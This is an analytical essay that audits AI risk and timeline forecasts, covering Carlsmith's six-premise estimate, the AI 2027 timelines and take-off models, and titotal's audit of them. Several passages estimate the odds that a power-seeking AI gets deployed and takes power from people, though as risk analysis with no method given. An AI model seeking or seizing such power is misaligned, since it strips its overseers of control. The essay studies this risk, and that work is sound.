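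Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along and had found no other route with a significant chance of success. He had also wanted the answer to be high, so he had no motive to invent obstacles. He agreed that it is hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, but thought that listing the steps still works better than guessing the overall probability. Businesses list steps this way to predict how many website visitors will buy something, with fairly good results.

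The business comparison helps Kaufman less than he suggests. A shop can measure what share of visitors put something in the basket and what share of those pay, but nobody has measured how often a government keeps using a dangerous AI after a whistleblower exposes it. Breaking an AI forecast into steps shows where people disagree, but it can't supply the missing data.

### Carlsmith's six premises

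The dispute over Carlsmith's report involves both kinds of error. The report estimates the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines such a catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without everyone dying. The AI in his argument can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. It makes plans to achieve its objectives and understands what gaining power would do for it.

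Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (co-founded by Yudkowsky), thought the estimate was far too low. He gave his own figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies. Each percentage below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
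| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

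Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the format, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If people give each step about 50% to sound reasonably uncertain, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce about 1.6%. Carlsmith's answer lies between the two. Soares also argued that later steps should get very high percentages. If the future has already followed the first few steps of someone's argument, that person was probably right about some underlying cause, which makes the remaining steps likely too.

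Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. His appendix gives a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His better reply is that some claims do have several parts. The chance that lightning strikes someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery, should be the product of several small numbers. He thought the argument about AI needed at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to do so. He saw little reason for the technical difficulty to depend on the arrival date or on how well society responds.

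The format seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement, since Soares got 77% with the three-premise version, only eight points more than with the six-premise version. Most of the gap between him and Carlsmith comes from the third and fifth premises. Soares expects safe AI to be very hard to build, and he doubts that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would stop there. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that doubt and was thinking of raising his figure for the fifth premise.

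In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had accepted the criticism of his method or changed his mind about AI. He had never claimed much precision. His total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and he described 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. The argument also felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. That doubt applies more strongly to *AI 2027*.

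### Estimating the probability of an outcome

A better estimate starts with an outcome and a deadline, such as an AI beyond human control taking power by the end of 2035, and then considers which events in the story are necessary for that outcome. In *AI 2027*, the outcome could happen without the theft of Agent-2, the leaked memo, the committee or the false peace treaty. Perhaps four necessary steps remain. The percentages here are invented.

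| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | What happens if the step fails | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that far exceeds humans | 60% | No such AI by 2035 | 40% |
| It has goals that would lead it to seize power | 40% | The AI has no such goals | 36% |
| Its makers put it to wide use anyway | 60% | They hold it back | 9.6% |
| It succeeds in taking power | 50% | People stop it | 7.2% |

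In the remaining 7.2% of futures, all four steps happen and the AI takes power. That 7.2% and the chances of the four kinds of failure add up to 100%, so raising the chance of takeover means lowering the chance of at least one failure. Writing down the failures therefore makes it harder to repeat the mistake of Tetlock's experts.

The takeover total should also include other routes. For example, an AI that doesn't far exceed humans might take power if millions of copies of it already run important systems. If this has a 5% chance of happening in the 40% of futures without a more capable AI, two percentage points move from the first row to the takeover total, raising it to 9.2%. The total excludes futures in which a few people use an obedient AI to seize power, however bad they may be, because humans still control the AI.

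The answer can depend on whether one breaks catastrophe or survival into steps, so it is worth doing both. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, and defenders of *AI 2027* can make the same objection to Marcus's eight steps. If someone gets a 9% chance of catastrophe from one list and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other, at least one list contains unnecessary steps or percentages that they don't believe.

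The percentages for the separate steps can be more useful than the total. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given only a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether a given policy would change that chance, and they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. In the invented example, if better testing cut the chance that companies widely deploy a dangerous AI from 60% to 30%, the chance of a takeover would fall from 9.2% to 5.6%. Someone who disagreed could say which percentages they would change.

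## Checking the timeline model behind the date

The first row of such a table is the chance that companies build AI far beyond human ability, and estimating it requires some idea of how fast AI will improve. *AI 2027* takes this from its timelines supplement, in which Lifland and colleagues use two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. They published their code and offered money for good criticism. Two outsiders earned it by criticizing the model in detail, so this part of the scenario has been checked more thoroughly than most forecasts.

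### METR's time horizon

Both methods use a measurement from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives AIs the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to each AI's results, showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The task length at which the curve passes through 80% is the AI's 80% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so it succeeded about four times in five at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works on them.

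From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. From 2024 onwards it doubled about every 3.5 months, though that figure comes from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

They also had to guess what horizon a superhuman coder would need. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so an AI with a long horizon on them may not be able to do real work of the same length. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, but ten years on a longer version of METR's tasks. His 80% interval for the ten-year figure ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half.

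### Extending the trend

The first method starts at a horizon of 15 minutes and extends the trend to the required horizon. It then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and allows for companies having better models than they release. The program repeats this calculation many times, drawing most inputs at random from the forecasters' intervals.

The shape of the trend is one of those inputs. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 50%, to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. They gave 45% and 40%, respectively, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Each gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down.

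The supplement describes the superexponential curve in words, but the equation is easy to derive. Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and *a* the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time taken by *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − a) + T₀(1 − a)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Each doubling multiplies the starting horizon H₀ by two, so the horizon after *n* of them is H₀ × 2ⁿ. Solving the first equation for *n* and putting the result into the second gives:

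H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when *a* is 10%), so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks. The horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/a = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. In the table, a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
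| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 40 | 119 hours | About 240 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are hard to tell apart in the first year but differ widely by the third. After month 45, the superexponential formula gives no meaningful value. A formula that works only over a limited range can still be useful, but the forecasters needed a good reason to choose this one.

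These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The program also assumes that AIs speed up research as they improve, so that progress takes less calendar time. As a result, even the curve labelled "exponential" bends upwards when plotted against calendar time, which the supplement did not at first make clear.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The forecasters preferred their second method. It starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and asks when an AI will score 1.5 on it, roughly what the best human would get. The forecasters then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each gap would take to close. Their medians were:

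| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working much faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
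| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The first row comes from the time-horizon trend. FutureSearch's estimate for that row was the fastest of the three, but its final date was later because its estimates for everything else were slower, and there was much less data for most of those. The second method therefore makes it easy to see where forecasters disagree, but the disagreements are still hard to resolve.

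With the first method, both Lifland and Jurkovic got a median of 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. The second method gave 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

### A sloth with an abacus

Soon after the launch, a Reddit user called Peter Johnson changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported the complaint as being that, under the model, even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

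The superexponential curve becomes infinite in month 45 whatever the starting horizon H₀, because H₀ doesn't appear in the formula for that date, T₀/a. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches Lifland's ten-year requirement in month 37. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 36 doublings further back, it does so just before month 45. On the exponential curve, the same change would move the date from about 6 years away to almost 20. Johnson's median moved as far as it did because about half the runs didn't use the superexponential curve.

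Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that their "quick-and-dirty" way of building the trend did not work for arbitrary starting points. They later gave a better answer, that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is, not on the date, so a lower starting horizon should mean a longer first doubling. With Johnson's starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 160 years.

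A more practical problem remains. Lifland's requirement of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half, but the superexponential curve reaches them less than eight months apart. If neither the starting point nor the end point makes much difference, the forecast date depends almost entirely on T₀ and *a*. The forecasters gave T₀ a wide interval but fixed *a* at 10% in every superexponential run. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30.

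The omission was one of the main findings of a long audit in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. By then, Lifland had begun letting *a* vary in a revised version. He and Kokotajlo rejected titotal's related suggestion that the 15 minutes should also have an uncertainty range, saying it would barely change the result. They are right about that, for the reason Johnson found.

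### Running the model backwards

A backcast runs a model into the past to see whether it reproduces what happened. titotal tried this with the part of the program that estimates how much AI speeds up research. That part used a multiplier of about 1.1 for early 2025, meaning that AI made algorithmic progress 10% faster, and 8.5 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. When titotal ran it back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research by about 40%. Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

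The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage, but the program applied the percentage to the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it used a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug also made future research too fast in the model, and fixing it made the median date nine months later.

The bug also distorted the backcast of the time horizon. With it fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential one fits it worse. A rough calculation that leaves out any speed-up from AI shows the same pattern. For mid-2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the superexponential formula gives a horizon of about 4 seconds, while an exponential curve with a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives about a tenth of a second. METR's figure for GPT-3 is 2 seconds.

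Lifland and Kokotajlo say they were lucky that the corrected curve fits so well, because they hadn't run this test before publishing. They also put little weight on the oldest models, which METR measured with a different set of very short tasks. That is reasonable, but it means the good fit to GPT-3 is only weak evidence for the curve.

### A graph that didn't come from the model

A graph beside the scenario showed a smooth curve running through METR's measurements and up to the superhuman coder. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions with new AI models added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. But titotal could not find the curve in the code. The graph's caption described each doubling as 15% easier, not 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

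The forecasters agreed that the curve was a simplified illustration and that they should have labelled it as one or used a real model run. Months later, they discovered that, because of another bug, it wasn't the curve described in the caption either. They apologised, but argued that titotal was making too much of it. The published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so comparing new AI models with such a run would have made the forecast look better.

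They may be right about the direction. But there was no model behind the line, so new points that fall on it are not a successful test of one, though people naturally take them that way.

titotal found a similar gap between presentation and calculation in the second method. The supplement fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores and gets a date in 2026 for the score of 1.5. The simulation never uses that result. It draws the date from intervals that the forecasters chose themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on finding that a table in the supplement did list the intervals. The authors replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and reworded the text.

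The authors said they departed from the curve because nobody had reported a new record in early 2025, so the curve was probably a little too fast. That would be a reason for later dates, but Jurkovic's interval starts and ends earlier than the curve's, which runs from early 2026 to early 2027, so something else must have moved Jurkovic's estimate. The authors accepted that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it from later models.

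The forecasters rejected titotal's complaint that they had guessed the highest possible score. When titotal fitted the maximum to the data instead, he got about 0.5, which would mean that AIs had nearly stopped improving. The forecasters replied that METR's own solutions score 1.0, so 0.5 can't be the limit, and that an informed guess was better than a fit to so few points.

### Six curves through the same data

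METR had only 11 measurements. In the most damaging part of the audit, which doesn't depend on any bug, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some points. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required.

| Curve | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
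| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential, at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Steepening, but never infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of these. The first was wrong by August 2026, when every forecaster in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still had a median for full coding automation at least a year away. The data available in June 2025 could not have ruled it out.

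titotal also fitted two of the curve types as closely as possible to all the measurements. Each had three adjustable numbers, and there was almost no difference in how well they matched the past. One became infinite by 2030, while the other had by then reached a horizon of a few months. The full *AI 2027* model had at least nine adjustable numbers, which titotal thought far too many for 11 points.

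Lifland and Kokotajlo liked the six curves and said the section would have fit on their own blog. They disagreed that the model was too complicated. If AI speeds up research, they argued, a forecaster has to account for it somehow, and readers can criticise a number in a program more easily than a mental adjustment. This is a good reason to publish the number, but extra parameters don't make a forecast more accurate when the data don't determine their values.

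### Why the authors still expect superexponential growth

By late 2025, the forecasters thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance, even though they had given up two of their original arguments for it. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which titotal showed would make the underlying trend slower, not faster. The other was the recent speed-up in METR's data, which they now regarded as weak evidence.

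Their main argument is that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if companies can build, with a finite amount of computing power and research, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon because there would be no longest task it could do, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite.

titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon absurd, since even a thousand-year task would be an enormous achievement. The authors answer that the horizon is relative to humans. The AI doesn't have to solve infinitely hard problems, only to succeed often enough at whatever people can do, however long they take. Even so, the April 2025 supplement had expressed doubt about this argument. People also succeed less often at longer tasks, and if an AI's success rate keeps falling with length, it will eventually drop below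 80%.

The second argument is that an AI needs different skills as tasks get longer. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mainly takes more specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mainly takes getting better at planning, dividing up work and noticing its own mistakes. Those skills are useful in every long project, so improving them should lengthen the horizon quickly. titotal doubted that this applies to AIs that learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

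Both arguments are stronger for very long tasks than for the tasks that determine the date. Lifland guesses the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take somewhere between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his answers implied, he found the formula too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

In the original formula, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to about 2.1 by the time the horizon reaches a 40-hour week. If growth stayed exponential until that point, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach Lifland's ten-year requirement in month 60 instead of month 37. Someone can therefore accept the argument about infinite horizons and still expect the superhuman coder about two years later than the formula implies.

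Lifland's May 2025 revision allowed for such delays in many of its runs. His medians moved to 2029 with the first method and 2030 with the second. titotal thought the delays were as arbitrary as the original curve.

### What the mistakes cost

The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Correcting all the problems the two had found, plus a few smaller ones, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

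Lifland and Kokotajlo say that changes of this size are normal in a young field and that even a flawed model is better than intuition alone. They also point out that 30% is still a serious possibility, though much of that 30% depends on the disputed curve. Lifland had said in June that someone who ruled out built-in superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should still give the end of 2027 more than 10%. The audit therefore weakened their central claim without overturning it, and showed that the apparent precision of the original result was false. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the supplement saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

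Lifland's own forecast held up better than his model. His overall median of 2030 was already later than either method's, partly because he expected there to be mistakes he didn't know about.

### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on the last day of 2025, replaced both methods with a single one. It still extends METR's trend, but the horizon now depends on "effective compute", the computing power a company would need to match an AI's performance using today's training methods. More chips and better training methods both increase it. The trend can therefore slow if companies run short of chips or researchers, and speed up if AIs take over more of the research.

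The main milestone also changed from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is a lower standard than the speed and numbers required of the superhuman coder. For comparison, the team ran the new model for the superhuman coder. With every input at Lifland's median, the date moved from January 2027 on the old superexponential curve to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised inputs each added about one year.

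Part of the two-year change came from the bug that titotal had exposed, and part came from an assumption the team hadn't noticed, that software improvements never get harder to find. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever.

This version meets several of the objections. It no longer uses RE-Bench, it properly calculates the speed-up from AI, and it gives *a* a range of values with a median of 8%. Visitors to the project's website can change the inputs, including the shape of the curve. The result still depends on that shape. When Kokotajlo switched from superexponential to exponential growth and left his other inputs alone, the model's date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034. Exponential growth with a faster doubling time of four months gave 2030.

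Kokotajlo also listed reasons to distrust the measurements. The people who did METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which distorts the scale. An AI that gets better at some tasks can also get a *shorter* horizon because of the way METR fits its curve. Creating long tasks and paying people to do them is also expensive. Kokotajlo feared that METR would give up measuring by 2027, when forecasters would most want to know whether the curve was bending upwards.

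By August 2026, the AI Futures Project said the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people still disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. Critics had been attacking both points since the first weeks.

A further problem emerged in November. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's internal data show that the length of real research tasks its AIs can do 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. A forecaster could correct for a constant gap between benchmarks and real work by requiring a longer horizon, as Lifland did, but no fixed requirement will be right if the gap keeps widening.

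Other evidence from the same month suggests that the team overcorrected elsewhere. The new model had moved the date back mainly by assuming that AI's help with AI research would stay small for longer. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times.

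### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the team added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The first extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level that the forecasters think would accompany an Automated Coder. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capabilities. The second, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Each forecaster chooses how much weight to give these two methods and the time-horizon method.

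Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, because revenue and programmers' speed are different kinds of data. But one person chose the inputs for all three methods, which also use the same forecasts of chips and research. In a footnote, the authors concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. They add that Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift figures.

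### Auditing a model

That simple model has only three inputs, so it is a good one for repeating titotal's and Johnson's checks. The checks work on any forecast of this kind.

1. Write down the equation. Here, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The answer is May 2028.

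2. Find out where each free parameter comes from. The doubling time relies heavily on two staff surveys at Anthropic, seven months apart, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The first figure is a median for heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't quite comparable. They imply a doubling time of about 2 months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo went to 5 out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The 20 is a judgement informed by the larger model, which gives 32.

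3. Run it backwards. Kokotajlo's figures imply an uplift of about 1.2 in September 2025, close to the first survey. For April 2026 they imply about 1.6, when Anthropic's staff reported 4. For February 2026 they imply 1.4, but a METR study published that month found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The model's past lies between two sources that disagree, so the backcast neither confirms nor refutes it.

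4. Change one input at a time. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 delays the Automated Coder by less than four months. Lowering the present uplift to 1.2 delays it by a year. A doubling time of 10 months moves it to early 2030, and one of 3.5 months brings it forward to November 2027. Unlike the superexponential curve, this model does respond to its starting point, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the doubling time.

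5. Draw a rival curve through the same data. Suppose that AI eventually does 90% of coding work instantly, but people still have to do the other 10% at their old speed. The uplift could then never exceed 10, and the model's threshold of 20 would never be reached. The full AI Futures Model assumes that AIs will eventually be able to do all of it. At an uplift of 2, both curves could look much the same.

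## Checking the take-off step

Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, *AI 2027* would come true only if superintelligence followed by December. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) try to show that it could. They assume that the coder has arrived and that the company's computing power for training does not increase, so all further progress has to come from better software. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, without the long wait for better chips to be made in quantity.

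### From a century to a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI. They then divide that time by a speed-up that grows as the AIs improve.

| Gap | Time for humans alone, with 80% interval | Speed-up at the start and end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
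| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

They also give a 15% chance that the first gap doesn't exist, because the first superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher as well.

The speed-up rises by a constant percentage as the work gets done. If it goes from *a* to *b* while the AIs do *G* years of human work, the calendar time is:

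t = G × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the middle gap, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years.

The three medians add up to about nine months, as long as the story takes. The simulation's median for the whole sequence is 13 months, because the median of a sum of skewed quantities can differ from the sum of their medians. This puts superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

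The formula also shows which speed-ups the result depends on. The next table keeps the median human times but caps the speed-up.

| Ceiling on the speed-up | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 months |
| 250 | 13 months |
| 100 | 20 months |
| 25 | 5 years |
| 5 | 24 years |

A take-off of about a year is therefore still possible if research never goes more than 250 times as fast, but not if it never goes more than 25 times as fast. (In reality the company would keep buying chips, which would shorten the longer times.)

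### Where the numbers come from

The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best one. That step increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the superintelligent AI researcher as ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, which adds about 19 years (15 × 1.5² − 15). If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60 years, and the AIs would need 11 months instead of 4.

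This depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times the value of an AI's research doubles for each doubling of the total effort spent on improving it. Each improvement brings the next one sooner if *r* is above 1, and the process slows down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, who used a very similar rule in a 2023 report on take-off speeds, guessed 2 at the time and later 1.2. With an *r* of 1.2, the same calculation gives about 520 years instead of 19, and 8 years instead of 4 months.

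Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power new methods need to match old results, which misses abilities the old methods could never have reached. Davidson doubled *r* to correct for this, but they think that is too little. Their point is sensible, but they don't show how big the correction should be. Davidson also gave a 50% chance that full automation of AI research would produce three years of progress in one year, so he wasn't predicting a slow take-off either.

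The speed-ups are even less certain. To estimate the first, Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways in which abundant coding labour would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and guess a range for each. The guesses multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gives 417. They said this "feels too high" and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

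The figure of 26 starts with six AI safety researchers' estimate that they would work at about 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of their usual computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research needs more computing power. They extrapolated from this to researchers who think 30 times as fast on the same chips, and got progress 7 times as fast. (The formula in their footnote gives nearly 8.) They then multiplied by 3 because there would be many more researchers and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best, and cut the result by about half because copies share the same blind spots.

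The 24 is based on estimates for a similar situation from five current or former employees of AI companies, which ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5. Because both 26 and 24 include the 2.5, their agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be, though Kokotajlo and Lifland found it surprising. The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

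In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to this supplement like the one on the timelines forecast, explaining that "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". From the start, the supplement had included phrases such as "just a guess" and "wildly guess" next to its figures. The scenario's chart of research speed doesn't show these caveats.

### How the Agents get better

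Marcus's complaint that nobody explains how the Agents improve is stronger for Agent-2 than for Agent-3, whose two techniques he dismisses as "science fiction mumbo jumbo". In the scenario, Agent-2 gets smarter every day because copies of it write synthetic training data around the clock. Such data works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to check made-up data about what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. Marcus adds that developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for close to a decade without solving driving.

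Kokotajlo and Lifland see much the same obstacle in the first gap. To turn an AI coder into a researcher, they would train it on tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or managing a team of AI coders, but they admit it is "really hard to get ground truth" for these. They give a 30% chance that the remaining problem is scientific, meaning someone has to invent a new method. In that case they expect it would take people 2 to 15 years, based on how quickly game-playing AIs overcame similar barriers.

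For the two later gaps, the forecast gives only the rule about effort and doesn't describe a mechanism. A forecaster can do without a mechanism when there is a long record to extend. People predicted for decades that chips would get denser, for example, without knowing which manufacturing methods would make them so. There is no record of AIs that are better than every human researcher, so Marcus's objection is much stronger for these two gaps, which account for 114 of the 118 human years.

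### The 5% that won't speed up

The software engineer Steve Newman disputed the speed-ups. In *When Decades Become Days*, on the blog Second Thoughts, he called *AI 2027* the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. But in an essay that Kokotajlo and colleagues summarise, he argued that the scenario is a bet against Amdahl's law. Humans alone would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, while the scenario's AIs take about one. Newman thought every part of the research would have to go roughly 250 times as fast, and he expected at least one part not to.

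Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. If a share *s* of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose 5% of AI research can't speed up, perhaps because it involves collecting data from people, and AI does the rest 250 times as fast. Research that took 100 days would then take 5 + 95/250, or about 5.4 days. That is only about 19 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only 20 times as fast. If the speedup never exceeded 19, the take-off would last more than six years.

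Kokotajlo and Lifland had replied to this objection in advance. They argued that Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but a better researcher would choose different tasks. If the company learned 13 times as much from each experiment because AIs chose better ones, a process that ran 19 times as fast would produce about 250 times the progress.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave another reply, which Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse. He imagines a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person. Pure mathematics has many different tasks too, but the copies could do all of them or learn to, so he expects progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best humans at every part of AI research, so slower humans would not need to do any of it.

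This answers the claim that some tasks are too hard to automate, but it relies on the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. An AI that can't do the hardest 5% of tasks doesn't yet meet that definition, so those tasks delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher but don't slow it down once it exists. Newman's worry therefore applies to the first gap, where Kokotajlo and Lifland allow four human years and an initial speed-up of only 5 times. Greenblatt accepts that the worry applies to superhuman coders, though he doubts it changes the final result much.

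The mathematicians in his example also don't need computers, while AI researchers need a great many. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. Greenblatt agrees that this could be very important, and thinks Newman should have argued from it directly. He expects better "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, to get around much of the problem. The best employee of an AI company probably uses computing power 10 times as effectively as the median one, so an AI ahead of the best by twice that gap would use it 100 times (10 × 10) as effectively as the best.

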